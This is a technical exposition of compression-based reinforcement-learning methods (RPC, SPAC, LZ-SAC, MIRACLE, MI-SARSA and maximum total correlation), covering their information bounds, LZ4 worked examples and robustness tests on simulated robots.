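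RPC extends the information bottleneck, a constraint on how much a network's output may reveal about its input. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a car's lane-keeping system. Its camera delivers millions of bits, but steering needs only the few that describe the car's position in its lane. If a controller ignores almost all of its input, corrupting a random part of that input will rarely change its actions. Earlier bottlenecks in reinforcement learning limited the information taken from each state separately. RPC sets one limit for the whole sequence of states, so a fact the agent could infer from the previous step does not count again.

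### An encoder, a model and a policy

RPC trains three networks together, along with a critic:

- The encoder $\phi(z_t\mid s_t)$ turns the current state into a probability distribution over representations and draws one of them, $z_t$.
- The policy $\pi^z(a_t\mid z_t)$ chooses an action from $z_t$ alone.
- The latent dynamics model $m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, before the next state arrives.

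In most of the experiments, the representation has 50 coordinates. For each coordinate, the encoder and the model both output a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation cannot fall below 0.1, which stops the encoder from passing on a coordinate with unlimited precision.

The goal is to maximise the return while the states reveal at most $C$ units of information to the representations over an episode:

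$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};z_{1:\infty})\big]\le C.$$

This mutual information is too hard to compute directly. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore replace it with a variational bound in which the latent dynamics model serves as the learned distribution, so the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\log\phi(z_t\mid s_t)-\log m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big]\le C.$$

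At the first step there is nothing to predict from, and a standard normal distribution takes the model's place. Because the constraint is a sum over time steps, it fits into the reward. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the modified reward is

$$\tilde r=r(s,a)+\lambda\big(\log m(z'\mid z,a)-\log\phi(z'\mid s')\big).$$

The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on the information penalty, during training. The weight rises when the policy uses more information than the limit and falls when it uses less. It starts at one millionth, so, as with CATS, the policy first learns almost without a penalty. The limit in the experiments is an average per observation. At $\gamma=0.99$, the limit for a whole episode is 100 times that average.

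Eysenbach and colleagues built RPC on soft actor-critic, with a critic that estimates future modified rewards. The critic sees the full state, because only the policy has to manage with little information. The other three networks all maximise the same quantity:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big(\log m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})-\log\phi(z_t\mid s_t)\big).$$

This objective trains the model to match the encoder, but it also pulls the encoder towards what the model predicted. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the form of the best encoder, which for $\lambda=1$ is

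$$\phi(z_t\mid s_t)\;\propto\;m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,e^{Q(s_t,z_t)}.$$

The agent uses its prediction by default, and an observation changes it only to the extent that the change raises the expected return. If the model is uniform and the representation is the action, RPC reduces to SAC's maximum-entropy objective. RPC therefore keeps SAC's bonus for randomness but applies it to the encoder, and adds a penalty for departing from the prediction.

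### The charge for one transition

The actual representations are continuous, but a discrete example shows the calculation. Suppose the encoder can choose among ten codes. After seeing the new state, it gives code 7 a probability of 0.8 and then draws that code. Without a prediction, each code would have had a probability of 0.1, so the penalty for using code 7 is $\log_2(0.8/0.1)=3$ bits. If the model had already given code 7 a probability of 0.4, the penalty would be only $\log_2(0.8/0.4)=1$ bit. Eysenbach and colleagues call the difference, here 2 bits, a refund for what the agent predicted.

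The table shows the effect on a task reward of 1 when information costs 0.1 per bit.

| Model's prediction | Probability given to code 7 | Information cost | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all codes equally likely) | 0.1 | 3 bits | 0.7 |
| Partly correct | 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| Same as the encoder | 0.8 | 0 bits | 1.0 |
| Misleading | 0.05 | 4 bits | 0.6 |

The agent is penalized more for a misleading prediction than for no prediction. The penalty for a single draw is negative when the model gave the code a higher probability than the encoder did. But the average penalty over the encoder's draws equals the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the model's, which is never negative.

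For the alternating sequence from the first section, RPC applies no penalty after the first step if the representation records which action is due, whereas a bottleneck that treats every state separately would apply a penalty of 1 bit at every step. Both methods apply a penalty of 1 bit per step to a policy that reacts to a random event at each step. RPC therefore penalizes the use of unpredicted information, not all information. In a fully predictable environment, a policy could depend on many details of the state with little penalty, provided the model had learned how they evolve.

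### Acting without observations

The policy can also act without new observations by using the latent dynamics model. From a starting representation, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next representation, and these steps repeat. Eysenbach and colleagues prove two results comparing the return of this open-loop policy with that of the reactive policy, which uses the encoder.

The first result, for positive rewards, is a lower bound:

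$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\ge f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{reactive}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\log r_t+\log m-\log\phi\big)\Big]\Big),\qquad f(x)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e^{x/\gamma}.$$

The expression inside $f$ is RPC's own objective, with the logarithm of the reward in place of the reward. Training on it therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the open-loop return. The second result limits the loss from switching off the observations:

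$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{reactive}}[R]-R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2},$$

where $R$ is the discounted return of a trajectory and $R_{\max}$ its largest possible value.

The proof of the second result compares the trajectories that the two policies produce. The dynamics are the same for both, as is the mapping from representations to actions, so these terms cancel in the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions, leaving exactly the accumulated information penalty. If this divergence is $C$ nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between the distributions by $\sqrt{C/2}$. If returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the average returns therefore differ by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$.

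When the policy uses no information, the second bound allows no loss, but the first is still below the true return unless the reward is constant. Both bounds weaken very quickly as the policy uses more information. Once $C$ reaches 2 nats, $\sqrt{C/2}$ equals 1, and the second bound allows the open-loop policy to lose as much as the maximum return. Eysenbach and colleagues note in their appendix that a useful bound at $\gamma=0.99$ requires less than 0.02 nats per step. Their experiments often use 0.3 bits (0.21 nats) per step, or about 21 nats over a discounted episode, which permits a loss of 3.2 times the maximum return. Even at 0.1 bits per step, the lowest rate in their tests with missing observations, the permitted loss is 1.9 times the maximum.

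The lower bound is also too loose to be useful. With a constant reward of 1, the discounted return is 99 whatever the policy does. The bound gives 99 at zero information, but at 0.3 bits per step it gives $99\times2^{-30}$, less than one ten-millionth. So neither result can explain how RPC behaves at the information rates in the experiments.

A robot-arm experiment gives more direct evidence. Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC to push an object to a goal, then searched for a single starting representation that would solve the task when the arm ran open-loop for 100 steps, and quickly found one. They also used one such representation, or two in sequence, for new tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. This approach learned faster than SAC trained from scratch, although SAC eventually did better at pushing an object around a wall.

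### The objection to the information bound

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You et al.) argues in an appendix that RPC's cost need not be an upper bound on the mutual information between states and representations. The derivation of the bound treats the probability of all representations given all states as a product of encoder terms, $\prod_t\phi(z_t\mid s_t)$. This would be correct if the representations did not influence the states. In control, however, the representation affects the action, which affects the next state, so later states contain information about earlier representations.

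A two-step example shows the problem. Suppose the encoder ignores the state and sets $z_1$ by flipping a coin. The robot moves left or right according to $z_1$, and the next state $s_2$ includes its new position. The encoder then ignores $s_2$ and sets $z_2$ by flipping another coin. A model that gives each outcome probability one half matches the encoder exactly, so the information cost is zero at both steps. But $s_2$ reveals $z_1$, so the mutual information between the two sequences is 1 bit. Over $T$ steps, the mutual information grows to $T-1$ bits while the information cost stays at zero.

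The information in this example flows only from the agent to the world. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, review a measure that separates the two directions. The directed information from a sequence $x$ to a sequence $y$ is

$$I(x_{1:T}\to y_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(x_{1:t};\,y_t\mid y_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information the $x$ values so far give about the next $y$ beyond what the earlier $y$ values already give. James Massey, who gave the measure its present form in 1990, also showed that mutual information is the sum of this forward flow and a flow from past values of $y$ back to $x$. In the coin-flip example, the flow from states to representations is 0 bits and the flow back is 1 bit. According to the review *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012), directed and mutual information are equal when there is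 no feedback. The bottleneck in ordinary supervised learning therefore avoids the problem, because a classifier's output does not change its input.

RPC's cost does bound the directed information from states to actions. This follows from a short derivation, not from a theorem in either RPC's paper or the one by You and colleagues. The accumulated cost is the KL divergence from the reactive policy's trajectories to those of one particular open-loop policy. Leaving out the representations and comparing only states and actions cannot increase that divergence. Tsur and colleagues express directed information as a KL divergence too. In this case, it is the divergence from the actual behaviour to one in which the agent produces action sequences with their usual frequencies but regardless of the states, while the physics responds as normal. Of all open-loop behaviours, this is the closest to the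 actual one. Hence

$$I(s_{1:T}\to a_{1:T})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log\phi(z_t\mid s_t)-\log m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The inequality holds for every episode length, so it also holds for the discounted sums if we treat discounting as a chance that the episode ends at each step.

For robustness, the directed quantity is arguably the better one to limit, because a robot's actions are supposed to affect its states and a penalty on mutual information would discourage that too. In control theory, *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund, 2017) had already penalized the information flow from states to actions. One application is a controller that receives sensor data over a link with limited capacity, where the flow determines how much data the link must carry. The paper also proves that measuring the flow against a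 shorter history of actions can only overstate it. RPC's model likewise uses only one step of history, which makes its bound looser but keeps it valid.

The objection leaves the two open-loop results intact, because their proofs use the KL divergence directly. It does affect a third result, on generalisation. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each specified by $b$ random bits. They bound the probability that a policy's return in one of these differs from its overall average by more than $\epsilon$:

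$$P\big(|R(\hat{\mathcal M})-R(\mathcal M)|>\epsilon\big)\le\frac{C+1}{2b\epsilon^2-1}.$$

This bound comes from a theorem about learners that use little information. The theorem applies only if $C$ limits that information, and You and colleagues dispute that it does. They also show that RPC's cost can be rederived from total correlation, without any claim about mutual information.

### Cautious behaviour and its price

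Because the penalty is part of the reward, it changes what the agent does as well as what it perceives. Eysenbach and colleagues showed this in two simulated driving tasks that reward fast progress. In the first, the car could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Policies with lower information limits overtook fewer cars, since overtaking requires knowing precisely where the other cars are. In the second task, overtaking was impossible. The policy used more bits whenever another car was within 15 metres, and a policy limited to 0.1 bits per observation stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front.

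The compressed policy for a simulated walking robot took longer and fewer steps, because it needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the policy used more bits for observations that mattered more for future reward. As the limit tightened from 10 bits per observation to 0.3, the number of coordinates it used in its 50-coordinate representation fell from 10 to 2.

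The main comparison of returns covered four tasks with numerical states and two with camera images, using five training runs each. The alternatives were two bottlenecks that compress each state separately and a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, with a bottleneck. On Walker, with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the mean returns were:

| Method | Return at 0.3 bits |
|---|---|
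| RPC | 3,562 |
| Recurrent network with a bottleneck | 1,978 |
| Bottlenecks on separate states | about 530 |

One of the two bottlenecks on separate states also includes the information cost in the reward, so its policy could seek out easier situations too. It lacks the prediction, which appears to account for most of RPC's advantage at this limit. The recurrent network could in principle have learned the same predictions. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that it did worse because such networks are hard to train.

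These figures compare methods under the same information limit, not with an unrestricted policy. Eysenbach and colleagues name lower reward on the training task as the main limitation of RPC and doubt that anyone can remove it. In later tests by You and colleagues, their own implementation of RPC scored below plain SAC on six of eight tasks. The information penalty may also hamper exploration, because the states the agent would learn most from can be the hardest to predict.

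### Missing observations, attacks and changed physics

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RPC's predictions most directly by removing observations at random. When an observation was missing, the agent used the model's prediction as its representation. They compared this with the recurrent network and with ordinary policies combined with a separately trained model of the environment. With no observations missing, all methods performed similarly on HalfCheetah and Walker. As more went missing, RPC kept a higher return than the others, although none of the methods had been trained with missing data. The information limit was 0.1 bits on HalfCheetah and 3 bits on Walker, so the result does not come from using one limit for every task.

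A missing observation is easier to handle than a noisy one in one respect, because the agent can detect that it is missing and use its prediction instead. RPC has no such signal when an observation is noisy, so the encoder processes the corrupted state as usual and the policy acts on the result without using the model's prediction. Any protection must then come from an encoder that has learned to ignore most of its input.

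Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with deliberate attacks instead of random noise. On the four-legged Ant, an adversary altered every observation in an episode in the direction that most reduced the expected return, without changing the robot's true state. Policies with lower information limits had higher returns under this attack. A second attack moved the robot itself into a slightly different state, starting from 20 states that each policy had visited. This attack flipped the robot over when its policy used 3 bits or more per observation, but policies that used less information stayed upright. Such attacks follow the gradient of an estimated value, so an inaccurate estimate can weaken the attack and make a policy look more robust than it is.

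To test robustness to changed dynamics, Eysenbach and colleagues made every part of the Ant heavier or reduced the friction of its body. They used much larger changes than earlier studies because standard policies already coped with small ones. Compressed policies held up better than an uncompressed policy in both tests. A limit of 0.3 bits led to somewhat lower performance but more robustness than a limit of 3 bits.

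In the earlier balancing example, weak reactions were a disadvantage when the physics changed, so the success with heavier bodies may come from behaviour that needs fewer corrections, such as a stable gait. The deployed policy also still receives every state. It uses its model only when observations are missing, so a model that no longer fits the physics does no harm while they keep arriving.

The attacks and the tests of mass and friction compared RPC with an uncompressed policy or with RPC at other information limits, but not with a bottleneck applied to each state separately. They support the claim that using less information makes a policy more robust, but they do not show that predicting across time steps adds to that robustness, except when observations are missing. All of these tests used a single robot, the Ant, and none added random noise to observations or actions.

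### Policy compression for single decisions

A recent study shows what compression does without any prediction across time. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, modify SARSA, a classic algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state. Their version, MI-SARSA, uses the reward

$$\hat r_t=r_t-\beta\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log p(a_t)\big),$$

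where $p(a)$ is a running average of how often the agent has chosen each action. The penalty is large when a state calls for an action that the agent rarely takes. Since $p(a)$ does not depend on the previous action or state, strict alternation costs 1 bit at every step here, however regular it is.

Wu and Sims designed the method mainly as a model of human decisions, in which a higher information cost means a slower response. They also tested how it performs when the environment changes. The agent moved through a grid with deadly holes (Frozen Lake) or along the edge of a cliff (Cliff Walking). The holes or added monsters changed position after every 100 episodes, giving 20 environments in total. They repeated this with 50 random seeds for each of 51 values of $\beta$ between 0 and 5.

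To measure robustness, Wu and Sims subtracted the average return over the last 20 episodes before an environment switch from the average over the first 20 episodes after it. With a weak penalty, the return dropped after a switch. Strengthening the penalty reduced the drop, but in both tasks it also steadily lowered the return that the agent eventually reached in each environment. At the highest penalties, the return rose after a switch. They caution that this need not indicate useful transfer, because a heavily penalised agent learns so slowly that it may still be improving when the environment changes.

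The agent keeps learning after each switch, so even the first 20 episodes include some adaptation, whereas RPC's tests froze the policy before changing the physics. The measure is also an absolute difference in return, not a ratio like retention, so an agent that has learned little before a switch will tend to show a small drop even if its policy is no more robust.

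## SPAC and LZ-SAC, which reward compressible action sequences

MI-SARSA compares each action with how often the agent takes it overall, so its penalty ignores the order of the actions. Saanum and colleagues built two versions of SAC that compare each action with the ones before it and favour sequences that a compressor can store in few bits. Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC) uses a neural network that learns to predict the next action, and Lempel-Ziv Soft Actor-Critic (LZ-SAC) uses LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program. Both methods compress the agent's actions, unlike RPC, which compresses its perceptions.

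### From MIRACLE to SPAC

All of these methods compare the policy with a prior, a distribution over actions that does not depend on the current state. SAC's prior is uniform. In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) replaced it with a learned prior $p(a)$ in an algorithm called MIRACLE. They show that the best prior for a given policy is the policy's average distribution of actions. With this prior, the average penalty is the mutual information between the current state and action.

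Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared MIRACLE with a version of SAC that differed only in the prior, with ten training runs per task. MIRACLE consistently did better on simulated robots with few dimensions. Results on complex robots were mixed, with a clear gain on Ant. They caution that the penalty pulls the policy towards its past actions, which may not be the best ones.

SPAC gives the prior a memory. Its modified reward is

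$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log q(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau:t-1})\big),$$

where $q$ is a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, that predicts each action from up to 20 earlier ones. The transformer and the policy train together on the same objective.

The table shows the average penalty per step, in bits, for an agent with two possible actions once the prior has fully learned the behaviour. In the last column, the policy copies a new random bit from a sensor at every step.

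| Method | Same action every time | Strict alternation | Coin flips by the policy | Copying a random sensor bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (uniform prior) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MIRACLE | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SPAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Coin flips cost nothing because SPAC keeps SAC's bonus for randomness, which exactly cancels the cost of unpredictability that the policy generates itself. What remains is the cost of reacting to the state in ways that past actions do not predict. With a perfect predictor that remembers all past actions, the average cost is

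$$H(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1})-H(a_t\mid s_t)=I(s_{1:t};a_t\mid a_{1:t-1}),$$

which is one term of the directed information from states to actions. A less accurate predictor can only raise the cost. Saanum and colleagues describe the cost as an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions. That holds for MIRACLE's prior but not always for a prior with memory. Under strict alternation, the state and the action share 1 bit at every step, yet SPAC's cost is 0.

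A navigation example in their paper shows how the priors differ. The shortest path to a goal alternates between moving up and moving right. After training, the agents with sequence priors took this path, while SAC wandered among several paths and MIRACLE went all the way up before turning right.

Because the critic counts future penalties, a SPAC agent can also plan to be predictable. Saanum and colleagues point out that the agent could even choose current actions that signal to the predictor what it will do next.

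### The LZ4 bonus

LZ-SAC replaces the learned prediction with a change in file length. If $g$ compresses a sequence and $\mathrm{len}$ measures the result, the modified reward is

$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\delta_t\big),$$

$$\delta_t=\mathrm{len}\big(g(a_{t-\tau:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{len}\big(g(a_{t-\tau:t})\big).$$

An action that lengthens the file by one byte has $\delta_t=-1$, and an action that does not lengthen it has $\delta_t=0$, so the "bonus" is usually a smaller penalty.

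LZ4 saves space by replacing a repeated stretch of data with a reference to an earlier copy. Under the rules in Collet's *LZ4 Block Format Description*, a reference must cover at least 4 bytes, and the last 5 bytes of the data always remain uncompressed. Data shorter than 13 bytes cannot shrink, so this example uses a longer sequence, in which each action takes one byte and the agent has already taken 20 actions.

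In the first case, the actions alternate between 5 and 9. The compressed file consists of:

- one control byte, which also holds the length of the copied stretch
- two bytes for the first 5 and 9
- two bytes for the distance back to the copied data
- one more control byte
- the last five actions, uncompressed

This makes 11 bytes. If the next action is 5, as expected, the copied stretch grows from 13 actions to 14 and the file stays at 11 bytes.

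In the second case, the actions are the first 20 digits of π. No sequence of four digits occurs twice, so LZ4 has to store every digit, plus a control byte and an extra byte for the length, for a total of 22 bytes. Adding the next digit increases the file to 23 bytes.

| Sequence | Next action | File length | $\delta_t$ | Effect on the reward at $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 5, 9, … | 5 | 11 → 11 bytes | 0 | 0 |
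| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, … | 6 | 22 → 23 bytes | −1 | −0.1 |

The signal is coarse, however. If the alternating sequence continues with a 7 instead of a 5, the file still has 11 bytes, because the 7 falls within the uncompressed ending. The extra bytes appear several steps later. This delay matters less in the real method, which stores each motor command as a multi-byte number, so the commands for a robot with many motors extend far beyond the last five bytes.

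LZ4 also finds only exact repetitions, so Saanum and colleagues multiply every command by 100 and round it down before compression. Commands of 0.501 and 0.507 then count as the same, but LZ4 treats 0.50 and 0.51 as no more alike than 0.50 and −0.90. In a test on three tasks with three training runs each, two decimal places worked best on average. LZ-SAC lost its advantage when the rounding was much coarser, because all behaviour then looks alike, or much finer, because nothing then repeats.

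The two parts of the penalty also have different units, since LZ4's output is measured in bytes and $\log\pi$ in nats. On tasks with camera images, multiplying the LZ4 term by 0.5 slightly improved the results.

### A moving prior and a fixed one

SPAC's modified reward changes during training, even if the task does not, because its predictor is still learning. If the policy discovers a new, perfectly regular gait, the predictor has learned only the old one and gives the new actions a low probability. The penalty therefore rises even though the behaviour has improved, and the policy may return to the old gait before the predictor adapts. LZ4 does not need training, so it shortens repetitive sequences from the first episode, whichever actions repeat.

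The learned transformer prior does have the advantage of being differentiable, so the policy can be trained with gradients that show which small change in an action would make that action more predictable. The compressed file length used in LZ-SAC has no gradient, so the actor learns about compressibility only through the critic's estimates.

To test whether the changing prior limited SPAC's performance, Saanum and colleagues trained transformers on the action sequences of finished LZ-SAC agents and kept them fixed while training new SPAC agents. Over three training runs, these agents learned much faster and reached higher returns than ordinary SPAC. This does not clearly show that fixing the prior helps, because the pre-trained transformers also contained information about successful solutions. Saanum and colleagues note that the approach resembles behavioural cloning, a form of imitation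 learning.

In both methods, the bonus depends on past actions, but the policy receives only the current state. Saanum and colleagues gave LZ-SAC a recurrent network that summarised its past actions and found only minor differences on three tasks.

### Why SPAC froze some motors

On the Walker, SPAC held one motor at a constant value for the whole episode and switched others between two extreme values. It moved forward mostly by pushing with its left leg.

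The penalty explains why the agent holds some motors constant and switches others between two values. SPAC's transformer has to predict every motor's action, and a motor that never changes adds nothing to the penalty. If a motor switches between two values, the transformer only has to predict when it switches, which takes at most 1 bit per step and nothing if the rhythm is regular. A motor that moves freely over 200 distinguishable levels could require up to 7.6 bits per step. The agent can therefore greatly reduce its penalty by not using a motor that contributes little to the task reward. Saanum and colleagues conclude that learned sequence priors are better suited to robots with few motors.

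A one-step penalty such as CAPS would also favour the frozen motor, but it would penalise switching between extremes more than any other movement. An action sequence can therefore be compressible and still contain the switching that CAPS was designed to remove.

### Returns and the control for randomness

The main experiment covered eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a two-link pendulum, making a fish swim, making a one-legged robot hop, making the same robot stand, making a four-legged robot walk, reaching a target with an arm, and making the Walker and the two-legged Cheetah run. Saanum and colleagues trained each method five times per task, for a million simulator steps each time, and then tested the trained agents without randomness in their actions.

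LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, MIRACLE and RPC on most tasks and often finished with a higher return. At worst it matched SAC. SPAC did well on the pendulum and the fish, but on the hopping and running robots it reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return. In the experiments of *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, however, which used 20 runs per task, LZ-SAC's mean return was below SAC's on all eight tasks.

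LZ-SAC acts less randomly than SAC, but that alone probably does not explain why it did better. When Saanum and colleagues doubled the task reward relative to SAC's randomness bonus, SAC still did worse than LZ-SAC. Reducing the incentive for randomness below its tuned value often lowered SAC's return.

Periodic movement does not seem to be necessary either. On three tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, LZ-SAC reached higher success rates sooner than SAC, often with a single smooth movement. On six tasks with camera images, its average return was about 601, compared with 546 for SAC. On the Cheetah, whose running gait should suit a compression bonus, LZ-SAC scored lower than SAC (307 against 396).

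Saanum and colleagues also divided each agent's return by the entropy of its actions to measure how much reward it earned per bit. SPAC had the highest ratio on five of the eight tasks, LZ-SAC on two and SAC on one. This entropy depends only on how often each action occurs, so a high ratio shows that SPAC used a narrow range of actions, as one would expect with frozen motors, but not that their order was regular. Later work, including *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, measures regularity by compressed file size, which depends on order.

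### Observation noise

The noise test added Gaussian noise to the observations, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5, and used 50 episodes at each noise level. It excluded the hopping task, on which only LZ-SAC had reliably learned anything, so LZ-SAC's lead in return at every noise level is an average over the other seven tasks.

The retention figures given earlier, 28% for LZ-SAC and 30% for SAC, come from the preprint by Saanum and colleagues. In the version published at NeurIPS, they are 20% and 17%, which reverses the order. The published version uses a weaker penalty on the four-legged robot, which may account for part of the change. The difference between the methods is too small and unstable for either version to give good grounds for ranking them by retention.

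In both versions, SPAC and MIRACLE started with lower returns but kept a larger share of them. At the highest noise levels, SAC's return had fallen to about their level, while LZ-SAC's remained higher. Saanum and colleagues take this as evidence that the compression bonus itself adds robustness, beyond producing a better policy to begin with. The published retention figures support that reading only weakly, and the preprint's figures contradict it. SPAC's higher retention may likewise reflect its lower starting return rather than a weaker dependence on observations.

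The experiments did not cover action noise or changed dynamics. Clipped action noise might harm SPAC less, since SPAC often chooses actions at the extremes of the allowed range. But a policy with frozen motors has fewer ways to recover from a push or a change in weight.

### Acting after 15 observed actions

To find out how much useful behaviour the priors contained, Saanum and colleagues let each trained policy choose the first 15 actions of an episode. The prior then generated the remaining actions, each from the previous ones, without access to the state. On the Cheetah, where the agent holds every action for four simulator steps, the policy controlled the first 60 of the 1,000 steps.

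SAC used a uniform prior over actions, and MIRACLE used a fixed distribution. For the LZ4 prior, Saanum and colleagues discretized the actions and gave higher probability to those that added less to the compressed file.

SPAC's transformer generally earned the most reward in the open-loop phase, as expected of a network trained on successful behaviour. On the swimming fish it did worse than random actions, but better when the observed part was extended to 25 actions. A predictor needs enough context to identify the movement it should continue.

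More surprisingly, LZ4 came close to the transformer on the Cheetah and Walker running tasks, even though it contains no information about robots or rewards. Given a short sample of a good gait, a rule that favours repetition was enough to keep the robot earning reward. This supports LZ-SAC's assumption that compressible sequences are a good place to look for solutions, at least for running.

However, the test concerns the priors, and the deployed policies still receive every observation. The test also excluded RPC's latent dynamics model, which Eysenbach and colleagues had used to act without observations. Saanum and colleagues left RPC out because, they said, its prior over actions is the same as SAC's.

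### The objection to predicting actions from actions alone

You, Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* that a model that ignores observations makes large prediction errors and therefore fails to measure how consistent the actions are. For example, suppose a robot always swings its left leg forward when its right foot lands. On uneven ground, the foot sometimes lands early. The robot still responds consistently, but the time of landing cannot be predicted from past actions, so SPAC penalises the swing as unpredictable.

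Whether this is a defect depends on what the penalty is for. Predicting from actions alone is a poor test of whether an agent responds consistently to the same situation, but a better test of how much its behaviour depends on incoming observations. For that second purpose, the predictor must not be given the observations. If it were given the full current state, it could learn to predict any deterministic policy, including one that copies random sensor bits, and the penalty would disappear for the behaviour most exposed to sensor noise.

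SPAC's form of the penalty still discourages useful corrections as well as unnecessary reactions. In the balancing example, the policy that reacted weakly handled sensor noise well but fell over when the physics changed. SPAC's low returns on the running robots may partly reflect the same trade-off, although the difficulty of training against a moving prior would also explain them.

Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough transformer could learn to predict complicated behaviour, so even a highly predictable sequence need not be simple. They suggest also penalising the length of the predictor's description. LZ4, by contrast, misses regularities that are not exact repetitions. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. A newly trained model predicted LZ-SAC's actions three and five steps ahead less accurately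 than SAC's. The model saw only the current action, so it could not use the longer repetitions that LZ4 rewards.

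## Maximum total correlation, which makes states and actions consistent together

RPC penalises representations that the agent could not have predicted, while SPAC and LZ-SAC penalise unpredictable actions. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* combines both aims in one objective. Its method, MTC, treats an episode's representations and actions as a single sequence and tries to increase its total correlation, which is the code length saved by encoding the sequence as a whole rather than each element separately. You et al. expect this to push the agent towards open-loop behaviour, such as a clean periodic gait, while still letting it react when a reaction earns enough reward.

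### The objective and its lower bound

As in RPC, an encoder $f(z_t\mid s_t)$ turns each state into a representation, and the policy acts on that representation. MTC maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\alpha\,C(z_1;a_1;\dots;a_{T-1};z_T).$$

The objective uses representations instead of raw states so that the behaviour only has to be consistent in the aspects of the state that matter for the task, and so that the encoder learns codes that vary less.

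For a robot, the joint distribution $p$ of the sequence and the separate distributions of its items are both unknown, so You and colleagues derive a lower bound in three steps. They begin by replacing the joint distribution with a learned model $q$:

$$C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q(z_{1:T},a_{1:T-1})}{\prod_t p(z_t)\prod_t p(a_t)}\Big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q(z_{1:T},a_{1:T-1})}{\prod_t p(z_t)\prod_t p(a_t)}\Big].$$

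The KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the value. The better the model, the less this step loses.

Next, they split the model into one prediction per item. A dynamics model $q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})$ predicts the next representation from all earlier representations and actions. An action model $q_\chi(a_t\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})$ predicts each action from the earlier actions and from the representations up to and including the current one. The bound becomes

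$$C\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})}{p(z_{t+1})}+\log\frac{q_\chi(a_t\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})}{p(a_t)}\Big].$$

At this point the bound still favours variety. A binary code contributes 1 bit per step if it takes both values equally often and can be predicted perfectly from the history, but it contributes nothing if it never changes.

The marginals $p(z_{t+1})$ and $p(a_t)$, which describe how likely each code or action is when the state is unknown, are still missing. In the last step, You and colleagues replace them with the densities that the encoder and the policy already compute:

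$$C\;\ge\;\tilde C=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})}{f(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})}+\log\frac{q_\chi(a_t\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

This is still a lower bound, because conditioning a density on the state never lowers its average logarithm.

Both predictors are recurrent networks (LSTMs) followed by a small ordinary network. In the experiments, they use a history of eight steps, and the representation has 30 coordinates.

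### What the last step loses

A new representation depends on the past only through the new state. The average of each state term is therefore a negative KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{q_\eta(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})}{f(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})}\Big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})\,\|\,q_\eta(\cdot\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t})\big)\Big]\;\le\;0.$$

The action term has the same form, with the policy in place of the encoder. So $\tilde C$ is never positive. It reaches its maximum of zero when the encoder, after seeing the new state, gives exactly the distribution that the model had predicted without it. With a perfect predictor, the state part equals

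$$-\sum_t I(s_{t+1};z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t},a_{1:t}),$$

which is minus the information that each new state adds to the history.

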